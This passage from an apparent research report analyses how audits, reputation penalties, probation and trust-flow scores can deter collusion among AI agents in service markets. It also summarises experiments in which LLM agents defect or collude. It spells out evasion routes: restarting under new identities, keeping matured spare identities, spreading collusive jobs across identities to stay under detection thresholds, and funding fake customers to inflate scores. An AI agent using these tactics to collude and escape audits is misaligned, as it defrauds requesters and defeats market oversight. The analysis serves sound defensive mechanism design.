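| Interactions with providers of random quality | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Ev-Trust did better than EigenTrust against fraud and kept honest providers in business for longer. But the last three rows add up to 34.2% of interactions for Ev-Trust and 31.2% for EigenTrust, so requesters under Ev-Trust dealt with bad or unreliable providers slightly more often. Ev-Trust's clearest advantage was in limiting dishonest raters. Requesters that deliberately gave good providers low ratings took part in 3.1% of interactions under Ev-Trust, compared with 30.4% under EigenTrust.

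The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence because the researchers scripted the cheating. They instructed fraudulent providers to start honestly and then switch to fraud, and normal providers to be helpful. The results therefore show how well requesters can avoid bad providers, but not whether a provider that is free to choose would stay honest for fear of losing work.

Even when a provider had a choice, a program had already calculated the expected payoff of each option. A sample transaction in the paper lists $27.78 for good work, $20.83 for poor work and $17.58 for fraud. The payment was $15 and good work cost $5, so most of the $27.78 must be the value of future business. The provider's profile therefore showed honesty as the most profitable option, much like the menu with rewards in the audit-rule experiment. This may also explain why the choice of model hardly mattered.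 The market completed about 90% of tasks successfully with each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model.

### Reputation among agents that are free to defect

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which twenty GPT-4o mini agents decided for themselves whether to cooperate. The researchers gave some agents public-spirited personalities and others self-interested ones, and ran each of three settings five times. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents earned 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The second was a voluntary energy-saving program. In the third, an investor entrusted money to another agent, which could share the proceeds as agreed or keep more for itself.

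In the reputation system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short assessment of its partner and of its own standing after each encounter, each with a score from −1 to 1. There is no central score. The agent then decides whether to keep the partner for future encounters and whether to gossip about it to others. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
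|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a very large difference here. Agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut off those that defected, so defectors lost future partners. Punitive reputation depends on this mechanism.

The prompts may explain part of the effect, though. RepuNet regularly prompts every agent to consider how others see it, to encourage good behavior, and agents without RepuNet got no such prompt. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of these reminders from the threat of losing partners. In the CARP experiments with dishonest merchants, a similar reminder had more effect than the penalty. A better test would keep the self-assessments but assign partners at random, so that a bad reputation had no consequences.

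In the energy setting, about 90% of the gossip was positive, and agents that others talked about more often had better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who are quicker to share bad news. If agents in a service market praise each other this readily, praise between colluders will be hard to distinguish from ordinary praise, and few agents will report a bad experience. This is a reason to base penalties on audit findings rather than on agents' reports.

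### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether penalties work, but they also differ in how much the agents knew about the consequences of their actions. Models responded strongly when a menu listed the reward for each choice, and fairly strongly when a notice explained their status and how to recover it. They responded weakly when they had to infer the best choice from a rule, or when they lost points without explanation. An auditor in a service market should therefore publish which transaction broke which rule, as well as lowering the agent's score. The agent may still not see this information, because its controller decides what goes into its prompt.

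An agent's response also depends on whether it acts alone. A model that rates its own answers can change its behavior on its own, but a colluder has a partner that keeps accepting its work and a shared history that makes the arrangement look normal. In *Institutional AI*, each firm could start competing at any time, and the firms never talked to each other, which may have made their collusion easier to break than an arrangement both sides had discussed. But in *Sticky Collusion*, pairs that had explicitly agreed to waive the rule were no less persistent than pairs that had slipped into it, so collusion can last without an agreement. In COLOSSEUM, exposing a pair's private messages removed most of its advantage without any penalty. The rest of the team could respond to the messages, whereas the pairs in *Sticky Collusion* worked alone.

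The studies also differ in the age and size of their models, but the effects of these differences are hard to isolate. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, while the experiment with the audit message used models from 2026. No study tested an old and a new model under the same penalties. All the models that faced fines or penalties for collusion were small or fast versions rather than the strongest available. A stronger model might respond more reliably to an expected loss because it can calculate that loss, but it could also work out which transactions an auditor is unlikely to check.

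### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments combines sampled audits, a reputation penalty and easily created new identities. In the two experiments on fines and penalties for collusion, a program checked every round or every unverified acceptance. Neither varied the chance of being caught, so they cannot show whether agents respond to that chance multiplied by the loss, q × L. A model might ignore a small chance of a heavy loss, even if q × L is the same as for a larger chance of a lighter loss.

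The losses also differ in timing. A fine reduces an agent's payoff in the same round, and the deposits in *Breaking the Secret* are money an agent has already put down. An agent that loses reputation mostly loses jobs it would have had much later. The two reputation experiments include such delayed losses, but in one the cheating was scripted, and in the other the prompts kept drawing attention to reputation.

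Only Wang and colleagues let new agents join during a run. In each round, newcomers equal to 10% of the population entered the market, and agents inactive for more than five rounds left. Every newcomer started with a trust score of 0.5. In the sample transaction, the requester accepted any provider with a score of at least 0.45. A newcomer could therefore get work immediately, while a fraudulent provider whose score had fallen below 0.45 could not. Whoever controlled such a provider would have done better to restart it under a new name, but the simulation didn't allow this.

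## Leaving a punished identity and starting again

The controller of an exposed agent can abandon the identity that carries the bad record. Re-instantiation means starting the same agent, or a copy of it, under a new identity. Whitewashing is re-instantiation done to get rid of a bad record.

The option to restart puts a cap on the punishment. Suppose a new identity costs k to set up, earns nothing for T periods, and then earns as much as the old one did. The period without income is its probation. However severe the official penalty, the controller loses no more than

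L = k + δ × (1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ) × profit per period

In the running example, let k = 1. Permanent exclusion cost the agent 49 when it could not replace its identity. With a probation of 10 periods, a restart costs 1 + 9.0, or about 10. The expected loss from colluding once is then 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, well below the gain of 2. Longer suspensions or a blacklist would not help, because the controller would restart the agent instead of accepting them.

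Restarting also makes habitual collusion profitable. If an agent colludes on every job, restarts after each exposure and waits out 10 periods each time, its present value is about 85, compared with 50 for an honest agent.

### How long probation has to last

Since k covers only 1 of the 25 needed at an audit rate of 10%, the lost income has to cover the other 24, which takes 34 periods. If probation stays at 10 periods, the audit rate has to rise to about 25%. The table gives the shortest probation that deters collusion at each audit rate.

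| Audit rate (a) | Loss needed (g / q) | Shortest probation that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | No finite probation is enough |
| 10% | 25 | 34 periods |
| 15% | 16.7 | 20 periods |
| 20% | 12.5 | 14 periods |
| 50% | 5 | 5 periods |
| 100% | 2.5 | 2 periods |

A restart is too fast for audits to deter collusion if the new identity reaches the old one's income before the setup cost and lost income add up to g / q. The time it takes to create the identity hardly matters. A controller may need only a second to launch a copy and register it, but if requesters ignore newcomers for 34 periods, the threat of an audit still deters collusion. If they hire newcomers after ten periods, the threat fails at a 10% audit rate, even if registration takes a week.

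These figures assume that a newcomer earns nothing during probation. If it earns half the normal profit, each period of probation costs the controller half as much, and probation has to last 193 periods. A short expected life in the market weakens probation further. With the 4% chance per period of leaving for unrelated reasons, even an identity that never earned anything again would cost its controller only about 17, so no probation would be long enough at a 10% audit rate.

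### Days or jobs

The example has one job per period, so the market can count probation in days or in jobs with the same result. For real agents, the choice can matter a great deal.

Suppose newcomers have to wait a fixed number of days. An agent that normally completes 100 jobs a day, with a profit of 1 on each, would lose 24 in profit after waiting about six hours. A one-day wait would deter that agent, but an agent that sells one job a month would lose almost nothing by waiting a day.

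Suppose newcomers instead have to complete 34 jobs without profit. An established agent may get only one job a day because demand is limited, but an agent that charges only enough to cover its costs might find 34 customers quickly. If it finishes in two days, the restart costs its controller about 3 instead of 25. The controller could also buy the jobs itself through another account.

A waiting period measured in days has the advantage that an agent cannot shorten it by working faster. However, a controller can register spare identities in advance and let them age while the first one is still working. A market could require both a waiting period and a minimum number of jobs, but the jobs are useful evidence only if they come from requesters that the controller does not run.

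### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Probation makes a market less welcoming to honest newcomers, but *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that in a large population, no rule for punishing cheats can do much better than one that burdens newcomers.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but a player can take a new identifier for free, and it then looks exactly like a newcomer.

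If players had to keep their identifiers, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Under this rule, everyone cooperates except against a player that broke the rule in the previous period. But if new identifiers are free, a player can defect, change its name and meet a cooperative partner in the next period.

Collective punishment can fix this in theory. If everyone defects forever after a single defection, nobody gains by defecting first. But people make mistakes and some enjoy causing trouble, and one defection of either kind would end all cooperation.

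Friedman and Resnick therefore consider a strategy they call "paying your dues". Veterans with a clean record cooperate with each other, and newcomers cooperate with everyone. A public random signal selects the periods in which veterans defect against newcomers. Let x be the share of players that leaves each period and y the probability that the signal selects a given period.

A veteran that defects out of turn gains 1. It then has to come back as a newcomer, provided it is still in the market, which has a probability of 1 − x. If dues apply, it probably meets a veteran and earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. With probability x it meets another newcomer and misses the chance to collect dues, a loss of 1. With a large population and rare mistakes, defection does not pay if

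(1 − x) × y × (2 × (1 − x) + x) ≥ 1

so the smallest sufficient y is 1 / ((1 − x) × (2 − x)). If 10% of players leave each period, newcomers have to pay dues about 58% of the time. The average payoff falls by x / (2 − x), or 5.3%, compared with full cooperation. The loss is only 0.5% if 1% of players leave, but 14% if a quarter do.

The proof that no equilibrium does substantially better has two parts. First, an established identity must be sufficiently more valuable than a new one, or somebody would cheat and return under a new one. Second, the least wasteful way to create that difference is for newcomers to give something up to veterans, because the veterans' gain offsets part of the newcomers' loss.

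Charging dues only after a period in which somebody cheated would rarely spare newcomers in a large population, because somebody errs in almost every period. Raising the dues with the number of recent defections would not discourage any particular player from defecting, because a single defection hardly changes the total.

The 5.3% cost is too low for a market with sampled audits, because this model assumes that everyone sees every defection. To deter collusion when audits expose only 8% of collusive acts, an established identity has to be worth more than a new one by 12.5 times the gain from cheating, which is the same loss of 25 as before.

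Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention new sellers on eBay who accept lower prices, and traders of game cards who have to send their card first if they have no reputation. Such dues waste less than leaving newcomers idle. A new translator that works at cost gives up its profit, but its customers get a cheap translation, whereas nobody benefits if requesters ignore it.

An entry fee is another form of dues. In the running example, a fee that raised k to 25 would replace probation altogether. But players differ in how much money matters to them. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given sum matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones, so a fee that deters the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. (Deposits and identifiers that cannot be replaced are the main alternatives, and a later section takes them up.)

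### Whitewashing in file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks faced this problem early. A network can give slower service to free-riders, who download files from other users without sharing any, but they can return under a new name. Feldman and Chuang's *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* cites measurements of the Gnutella network in which about 70% of users shared no files in 2000 and 85% were free-riders in 2005.

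Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, model users who differ in generosity and contribute if the burden is small enough for them. Because the network cannot distinguish whitewashers from real newcomers, it penalises everyone who joins. The penalty works in many of the cases they study, and performance suffers significantly only when turnover is high. The loss in the dues model similarly grows with the share of newcomers.

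A softer approach is to treat strangers according to how earlier strangers behaved. Users serve the next newcomer if recent ones mostly contributed, and become more cautious if most were free-riders. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) report that this nearly eliminated whitewashing in simulations, without an entry fee or a central registry.

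This result does not necessarily contradict the proof that newcomers must always start at a disadvantage, because the settings differ. The simulated users occasionally switch to whichever strategy seems to have worked best, rather than calculating their best strategy, so a strategy that does badly on average dies out even if one user could still profit from it. By default, the simulation also has only 100 users, each with a 0.01% chance of leaving per round, so about ten real newcomers arrive in 1,000 rounds. Suspicion of strangers does little harm when so few honest ones arrive. An open market for agents would have many more.

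### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

So far the gain from collusion has been fixed at 2, which is why a more valuable reputation always made an agent more careful. But requesters also trust a reputable agent with more work and money, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that weighs both effects.

They describe an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The score measures how good the agent's ratings are, and the depth measures how much evidence supports them. Together, these numbers determine v, the volume of business that requesters give the agent. An agent with a perfect score but no record gets no business, and neither does one with a long record of terrible work. A higher score brings in more business if the record is deep.

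In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee of m per unit of business. It also takes effort, and better work raises the score. A cheating agent takes a share θ of the business it currently handles and then continues from a worse position. If the market requires a stake, the agent locks up an amount s for each unit of business and loses it when it cheats. In this section's notation, the two options are worth

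cheating = (θ − s) × v − k + δ × (value of the position after cheating)

honesty = m × v − cost of effort − cost of locking up the stake + δ × (value of the position after honest work)

Gatta and colleagues call the difference between the first and the second the temptation function. The agent cheats when it is positive.

The result is easiest to see when there is no stake and reputations change so slowly that a single job hardly affects them. An honest agent then earns m × v in every period, with a present value of m × v / (1 − δ). One more unit of business adds θ to what the agent can steal and m / (1 − δ) to what it can earn honestly. If θ is the larger of the two, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

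In the paper's baseline, the agent can steal 70% of its business and earns a 6% fee. With a discount factor of 0.9, future fees are worth 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 per unit of business, less than the 0.7 it can steal, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation. With a discount factor of 0.925, future fees are worth 0.8 per unit, so the temptation falls as reputation grows.

Even as temptation rises, the agent may stay honest because cheating would force it to pay for a new identity and start over. In the baseline, a new identity costs 0.05, where 1 is the largest possible volume of business, and starts with a score and a depth of 0.01. At a discount factor of 0.9, the slow-change formula implies that the agent stays honest until its business reaches about 45% of the maximum. An agent with a perfect score reaches that level at a depth of 0.2. Cheating is profitable in nearly half of all possible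 combinations of score and depth, and these are the combinations with the best reputations.

Everyone notices the theft in this model, such as running off with customers' money, so the agent's reputation always suffers. Sampled audits are weaker because they expose cheating only some of the time. With the running example's discount factor of 0.98, future fees are worth 3 per unit of business, so a good reputation would be a strong reason for honesty if exposure were certain. But if the agent is exposed only 8% of the time, one more unit of business adds 0.64 to the gain from cheating, after subtracting the fee, and only 0.08 × 2.94 ≈ 0.24 to the expected loss. A better reputation therefore makes even this patient agent more tempted to cheat. Quiet collusion usually brings in less than outright theft, though, and if the agent can take less than about 30% of its business, a better reputation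 makes it more careful again.

#### What a stake changes

A stake counters the temptation to cheat because it grows with the business an agent handles. In the baseline, an agent that cared only about the current period would need a stake of about 61% of its business to make cheating unattractive at every level of reputation. This assumes that locking up money costs 3% of the stake per period. If the agent also cares about future fees, a much smaller stake is enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, the slow-change formula gives about 8%.

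However, honest agents pay to keep the stake locked up in every period, while cheats lose it once. If locking up money costs more than 1 − δ per period, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-change case, raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as locking up money costs less than the fee. They also find that agents that always stay honest put less effort into their work when the stake is larger, because extra business is less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

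#### The numerical results

To go beyond the slow-change case, Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer on a grid of 300 scores by 300 depths. A larger stake or a higher discount factor generally reduced the share of combinations in which the agent cheats.

The slow-change formula was accurate when each period replaced 0.1% of the score and depth with new information. It became unreliable at 10% or 20%, where a better reputation could raise temptation in some positions and lower it in others. The researchers chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from a real market. The agent in the model also calculates perfectly, unlike the language models in the experiments on penalties.

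### A forced restart or a damaged record

Gatta and colleagues also compare forcing an agent that cheats to start again with a new identity and letting it keep its identity but giving it a bad rating. They prove that the forced restart deters cheating more whenever the damaged record is still better than a new one, assuming each position has the same value in both cases. The full numerical solution generally gives the same result.

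An agent can lose much less business by keeping a punished identity than by starting again. Suppose an agent has a perfect score and full depth, and one period of cheating replaces 10% of its score with zero. Its score falls to 0.9 and its depth is unchanged. In the baseline, business equals the square root of score times depth, so the agent loses about 5% of its business. With a new identity, it would lose 99%.

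This result may seem to suggest that replaceable identities are good for deterrence. But the model imposes one consequence or the other, whereas in an open market the controller can often choose. It will keep the damaged record if that is worth more and start again if it is not. The loss on being caught is therefore the smaller of the two:

L = the smaller of (loss from keeping the damaged record) and (loss from starting again)

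In the running example, a restart costs 10. If an audit finding costs an agent 5 in future business, the controller keeps the identity and L is 5. If the finding costs 40, the controller restarts and L is 10. A market can stop controllers from continuing under an exposed identity by removing it from the registry or convincing requesters never to hire it again. But it cannot easily prevent restarts, because old agents are hard to identify among newcomers. Harsher penalties therefore increase L only until they cost as much as a restart.

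When reputations change slowly, an agent loses more by starting again under a new identity but less by keeping its identity after cheating. In the baseline, a new identity needs 23 periods to reach half of the full depth if each period replaces 10% of the record, and about 2,250 periods if it replaces 0.1%. But if the score changes just as slowly, an agent that keeps its identity loses only about 0.05% of its business for one period of cheating. For both losses to be large, trust must take a long time to earn and be destroyed by a single proven case of collusion.

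### What probation costs honest newcomers

Probation makes new identities unprofitable for a while, for honest newcomers as well as cheats. In the running example, entering the market is worth 48 to an honest agent without probation. A probation of 10 periods reduces this to 39, and one of 34 periods to less than 24. A firm that has to spend 30 on developing a better translation agent would enter in the first two cases but not in the third. Keeping such firms out protects established providers from competition, including those that collude. It also leaves requesters with fewer alternatives to an exposed agent, which weakens reputation as a punishment.

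More audits could replace part of the probation. Shortening probation from 34 periods to 10 saves an honest entrant the profit on about 15 jobs, but the audit rate has to rise from 10% to 25%. The extra audits over the entrant's life have a present value of about 7.6 times the cost of one audit, so the shorter probation is cheaper if an audit costs less than about twice the profit on a job. When an audit costs a dollar and a job costs a cent, long probation is far cheaper. This comparison counts the newcomer's lost profit as pure waste. If newcomers work at a discount and their customers benefit, the case for long probation is even stronger.

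Letting newcomers work creates another problem, because an agent starting probation has almost nothing to lose. If an audit exposes it on its first job, its controller pays 1 for a new identity and is back where it was. Even if the auditor checks every job, the expected loss is only 0.8, so the agent will collude for a gain of 2. Halfway through a probation of 34 periods, it has about 11 to lose, which is enough to deter that collusion only if the auditor checks at least 23% of its jobs. Requesters can limit the damage by giving newcomers small jobs that offer little gain from collusion, and larger ones as their record grows. But honest newcomers then take longer to recover their entry cost.

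## One controller running many identities at once

So far, the controller has replaced an agent only after an audit exposed it. But software is easy to copy, so a controller can register a second identity while the first is still trading. If an audit then exposes the first, the second has already finished its probation and can take over in the next period.

In the running example, a probation of 34 periods deterred collusion because a restart cost 25, of which 24 was income lost while waiting. A controller with a spare identity loses no income and only has to replace the spare. Suppose an identity costs 1 to create and 0.05 per period to keep. Over 34 periods, the replacement costs 1 + 34 × 0.05 = 2.7, so the expected loss from colluding once is 0.08 × 2.7 ≈ 0.2, against a gain of 2. The auditor would have to check more than 90% of jobs to deter collusion. If later payments are discounted,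 the replacement costs only about 2.2, and even checking every job isn't enough.

Longer probation does little against a controller with spare identities, because the present value of a spare identity's upkeep would be only about 2.5 even if it had to wait forever. But an honest newcomer with a single identity loses all its income during probation.

A controller that colludes on every job needs several spare identities, because an audit exposes the one it is using every 12.5 jobs on average and a spare takes 34 periods to mature. With seven spares, fewer than 2% of exposures would leave it with no mature spare. If the controller works honestly until the first spares mature and then colludes on every job, its present value is about 74, compared with 50 for an honest agent.

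Running several active identities also weakens the punishment because requesters who abandon an exposed agent may move to another one with the same controller. Suppose five equally good translators share the market and one controller runs three of them. If an audit exposes one of the three and its work spreads evenly over the other four, half of that work stays with the controller. The loss falls from 49 to 24.5, and the expected loss falls from 3.92 to 1.96, which is just less than the gain.

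Rules that protect honest agents from mistakes can make it easier for a controller with many identities to escape punishment. Suppose the market punishes an identity only after three findings against it. A controller that runs 30 collusive jobs through one identity has a 43% chance of reaching three findings. If it spreads the same jobs evenly over ten identities, the chance that any of them reaches three is about 0.5%.

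### What limits the number of spares

These calculations assume that a spare matures by waiting. If it has to complete 34 jobs for real customers instead, its cost depends on where those customers come from. If the spare takes them from the first identity and serves them at cost, the controller loses a profit of 1 on each job, and a replacement again costs about 25. If the spare finds new customers, it costs the controller very little, so spares are most expensive where customers are scarce.

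The market could also charge for the upkeep of each identity. But to raise the cost of a spare identity from 2.7 to 25, it would have to charge about 0.7 per period, or 70% of what an honest agent earns.

A third limit is that a controller has to pay for its identities, and on a public blockchain the payments can connect them. If an audit of one identity also leads to the spare, the controller loses both and has to start again, which costs about 28. To deter collusion, the auditor would have to find the spare about 88% of the time at an audit rate of 10%, or 39% of the time at a rate of 20%. A careful controller can make the spare harder to find by funding each identity from a different source.

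### Suspected fake reviewers in a real registry

Extra identities are useful even if no audit ever exposes anyone, because they can pose as customers and rate each other. This is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers in the ERC-8004 registry. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May, traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

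| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

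The cost in the last row is just the network fee. On each chain, one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score to 90 out of 100. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating.

A shared source of funds does not prove that reviewers have the same controller. For example, unrelated people who withdraw from the same exchange may appear to have the same funder. In some cases, the reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 did nothing afterwards. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings for 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain.

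Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9. The study shows that much of the rating is probably automated and coordinated, but not that requesters relied on the scores or lost money as a result.

The registration data also show how easy it would be to hide spare identities. A single transaction on Ethereum registered as many as 182 agents, and 53% of the agents there never provided a link to a description of their services. An old registration date is therefore weak evidence of an established business. But mass registration can be innocent. An account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

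### Scores that fake identities cannot raise

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that one participant can practically always pose as many unless a central authority certifies identities. The exceptions require unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having similar computing resources and proving it at the same time. An open market therefore has to assume that some reviewers are fake and use a score that fake reviewers cannot raise.

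Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, describe ratings as a network of links between agents. They prove that no useful score can resist fake identities if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of links and treats all agents alike. An attacker can copy the whole network with fake identities, one of which then has the same position as the most reputable agent. A symmetric score has to rate the two equally. Average ratings and customer counts are symmetric, so both have this weakness.

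A score can avoid the problem by starting from a particular requester, which knows it is not fake. One such score is the maximum flow, the most trust that can pass through the network from the requester to a provider if each link has a limited capacity.

Suppose a requester trusts two partners, A and C, with up to 30 each. A and C each trust a translator, B, with up to 10. B also runs four fake identities that claim to trust each other with 1,000. How much trust reaches one of the fakes?

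- Through A, the links have capacities of 30, 10 and 1,000, so 10 can pass.
- Through C, another 10 can pass in the same way.

The total is 20. B can add ten thousand identities, but every route to them still crosses one of the two links from A and C. To raise the limit, B needs more trust from someone outside its cluster. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to explain its payment system.

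If the market removes B, its fake identities immediately lose all their trust, because all of it came through B. But a spare identity that has served real customers keeps its own links. Maximum flow therefore prevents a controller from fabricating a reputation, though the controller can still earn separate reputations under several identities.

It also doesn't fully protect the ranking. If a rival receives its trust through B, B can overtake the rival by cutting the link between them. Cheng and Friedman therefore distinguish scores that agents cannot raise with fake identities from rankings they cannot improve that way.

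### Anduin: reputation from payments

*Anduin* calculates such flows from payments instead of ratings. To rate a new provider for a buyer, the system looks for other customers who have paid both that provider and one the buyer already uses. The amounts paid set the capacities of the links.

Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. Another customer has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new provider, N, while a third has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to score N:

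- The strict maximum flow is 4, because the buyer has only $4 of trust to pass on.
- The separate flow lets each customer draw on the full $4, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The pooled flow multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who paid both providers, so up to 8 can leave the buyer. The first customer can carry all of it, and the score is 8.

Fake customers can raise these scores only by paying providers that the buyer already uses, so paying each other has no effect. If the attacker controls none of those providers and no honest customer has paid the attacker's own provider, that provider's score cannot exceed what the fake customers spent at other providers.

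Ramji and colleagues tested the scores on x402 payments from the 90 days before 21 June 2026. For 813 buyers that paid a new provider in the next 30 days, they checked how often each method ranked that provider first among about 381 candidates. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Correct first choice | Cost of reaching first place for all buyers |
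|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers in common with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Separate flow | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The pooled flow predicts about as well as counting common customers, but is 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Manipulating it costs a fifth of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent. The strict flow predicts poorly because it gives many providers the same score. Counting all customers looks secure only because the most popular provider has so many. Reaching the top ten under that count costs $848.

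The protection is weaker against less ambitious attacks. An attacker could spend $291 to rank first with the largest buyer under the pooled flow, although that buyer had spent $12,612. Reaching the top 25 for all buyers costs $554. The attacker also receives services from the honest providers it pays, which it may be able to use or resell.

The test covers few buyers, because only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window paid anyone in the following 30 days. A buyer's next purchase also shows only what the buyer chose, not whether the work was good or whether someone steered the choice.

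The proof also leaves out the case that matters most here, a controller with an established agent and a spare. Suppose a buyer has paid the established agent $4. The controller can have 100 fake customers each pay $4 to the established agent and $4 to the spare. All the money stays with the controller, so it pays only network fees. At the study's average fee of 1.7 cents, the fees for the 200 payments total $3.40, plus fees for moving the money around. The spare's score for this buyer rises to 400 under both the separate and the pooled flow, but cannot exceed 4 under the strict flow.

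If the market removed exposed agents from each buyer's list of known providers, those agents' fake customers could no longer pass trust to the spare. But the controller can also let the spare serve honest customers, whose payments the system counts as real evidence.

The researchers worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle could benefit from a reputation system that runs on payment data and requires no other provider. The paper also cites Xiong and colleagues for the claim that ERC-8004 has fewer than 4,000 ratings in total, but they counted 155,300, of which about 3,000 are on Ethereum.

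### AgentValve: a limit on what a requester can lose

*AgentValve* uses trust flows to limit payments, rather than to rank providers. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the provider. A program on a blockchain then reserves that amount on every link along the route until the buyer gives feedback:

- After positive feedback, the trust becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the provider worth the amount it paid.
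- After negative feedback, the reserved trust disappears permanently.
- After neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, the trust becomes available again without a new link.

In the example with translator B, suppose the requester pays B 10 through A and reports bad work. The requester's link to A falls from 30 to 20, and A's link to B falls to zero. Only 10 can now reach B and its fakes combined. The penalty therefore affects the whole cluster, even if nobody knows which identities belong to it.

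A new provider has no links, so it pays a non-refundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust from one of a few accounts that the system assumes to be honest. Ten spare identities with 10 units of trust each would cost 100. An honest newcomer pays the same fee for each unit of trust, so the fee is another form of dues.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed the same, but under two rules that simply added up feedback, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. This result follows from the proof, so the tests of practicality are more informative. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The network did not contain enough trust for 44 of them, and even the loosest route limits allowed only 50. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through.

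Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, while the median x402 payment is $0.01. The system would therefore suit only expensive jobs.

Malicious buyers can also use negative feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. The length of the routes limits the damage. If a route can have up to six links, each dollar an attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most five dollars of trust. An attacker can also block other payments by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass.

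AgentValve limits the loss at any one moment but not over time, which is its main shortcoming for this report's question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if buyers fail to notice bad service before the deadline, the trust returns and the provider can cheat again. Many forms of collusion, including overpriced referrals, go unnoticed in this way. Audit findings could replace the missing complaints, but the paper does not test this. The researchers are affiliated with Purdue University, Google and the blockchain company Mysten Labs, and both companies could benefit if such markets grow.

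### Should a copy inherit the original's record?

Both systems treat each account as a separate participant, although two accounts may run the same program. Whether they should share a record depends partly on what counts as "the same". *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, and the individual running instance. An agent may also have authority delegated by a person or organisation.

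If an agent's record measures ability, a copy with the same model, instructions and tools can reasonably inherit it. A copy of a good translator will probably translate well too. Sharing only the model is not enough to justify inheriting the record, because unrelated firms can build very different agents on the same model.

If the record serves as a punishment, it should follow whoever controls the agent's behavior and keeps its earnings. Otherwise, the controller could give each new copy the original's good record and lose only that copy if it is exposed. In the running example, the copy would face no probation and the loss would be only 1.

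Controllers also can't be allowed to decide after the fact whether a copy inherits another agent's record. They would claim that two agents are copies when the record is good and deny it when the record is bad. A better rule would let a copy use an existing record only if it also shares every later penalty. Copies that don't accept those terms would start on probation like any other newcomer.

The threat of exclusion is much stronger when copies share penalties. If ten copies each earn 1 per period and share a record, permanent exclusion costs their controller 490. An audit rate of 1% then gives an expected loss of 0.008 × 490 = 3.92, the same as for a single agent audited at 10%, so the auditor can check a tenth as many jobs for the same deterrent.

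But one mistaken finding also harms all ten copies. If 0.5% of audits of honest work raise a false alarm, an honest group loses about a fifth of its profit when the auditor keeps checking 10% of jobs, and about 2.4% when it checks 1%. The market should therefore audit each copy less often as the group grows, or reduce the penalty.

#### Updates and shared credentials

A record can also become outdated when the agent behind it changes. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model and software version in the identity, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would stop a controller from secretly putting a worse model behind a good record. But if every update also erased the reputation, honest agents would have to repeat probation after each improvement, and agents exposed as colluders could lose a bad record by making a trivial change.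 Noting the update on the existing record would be better.

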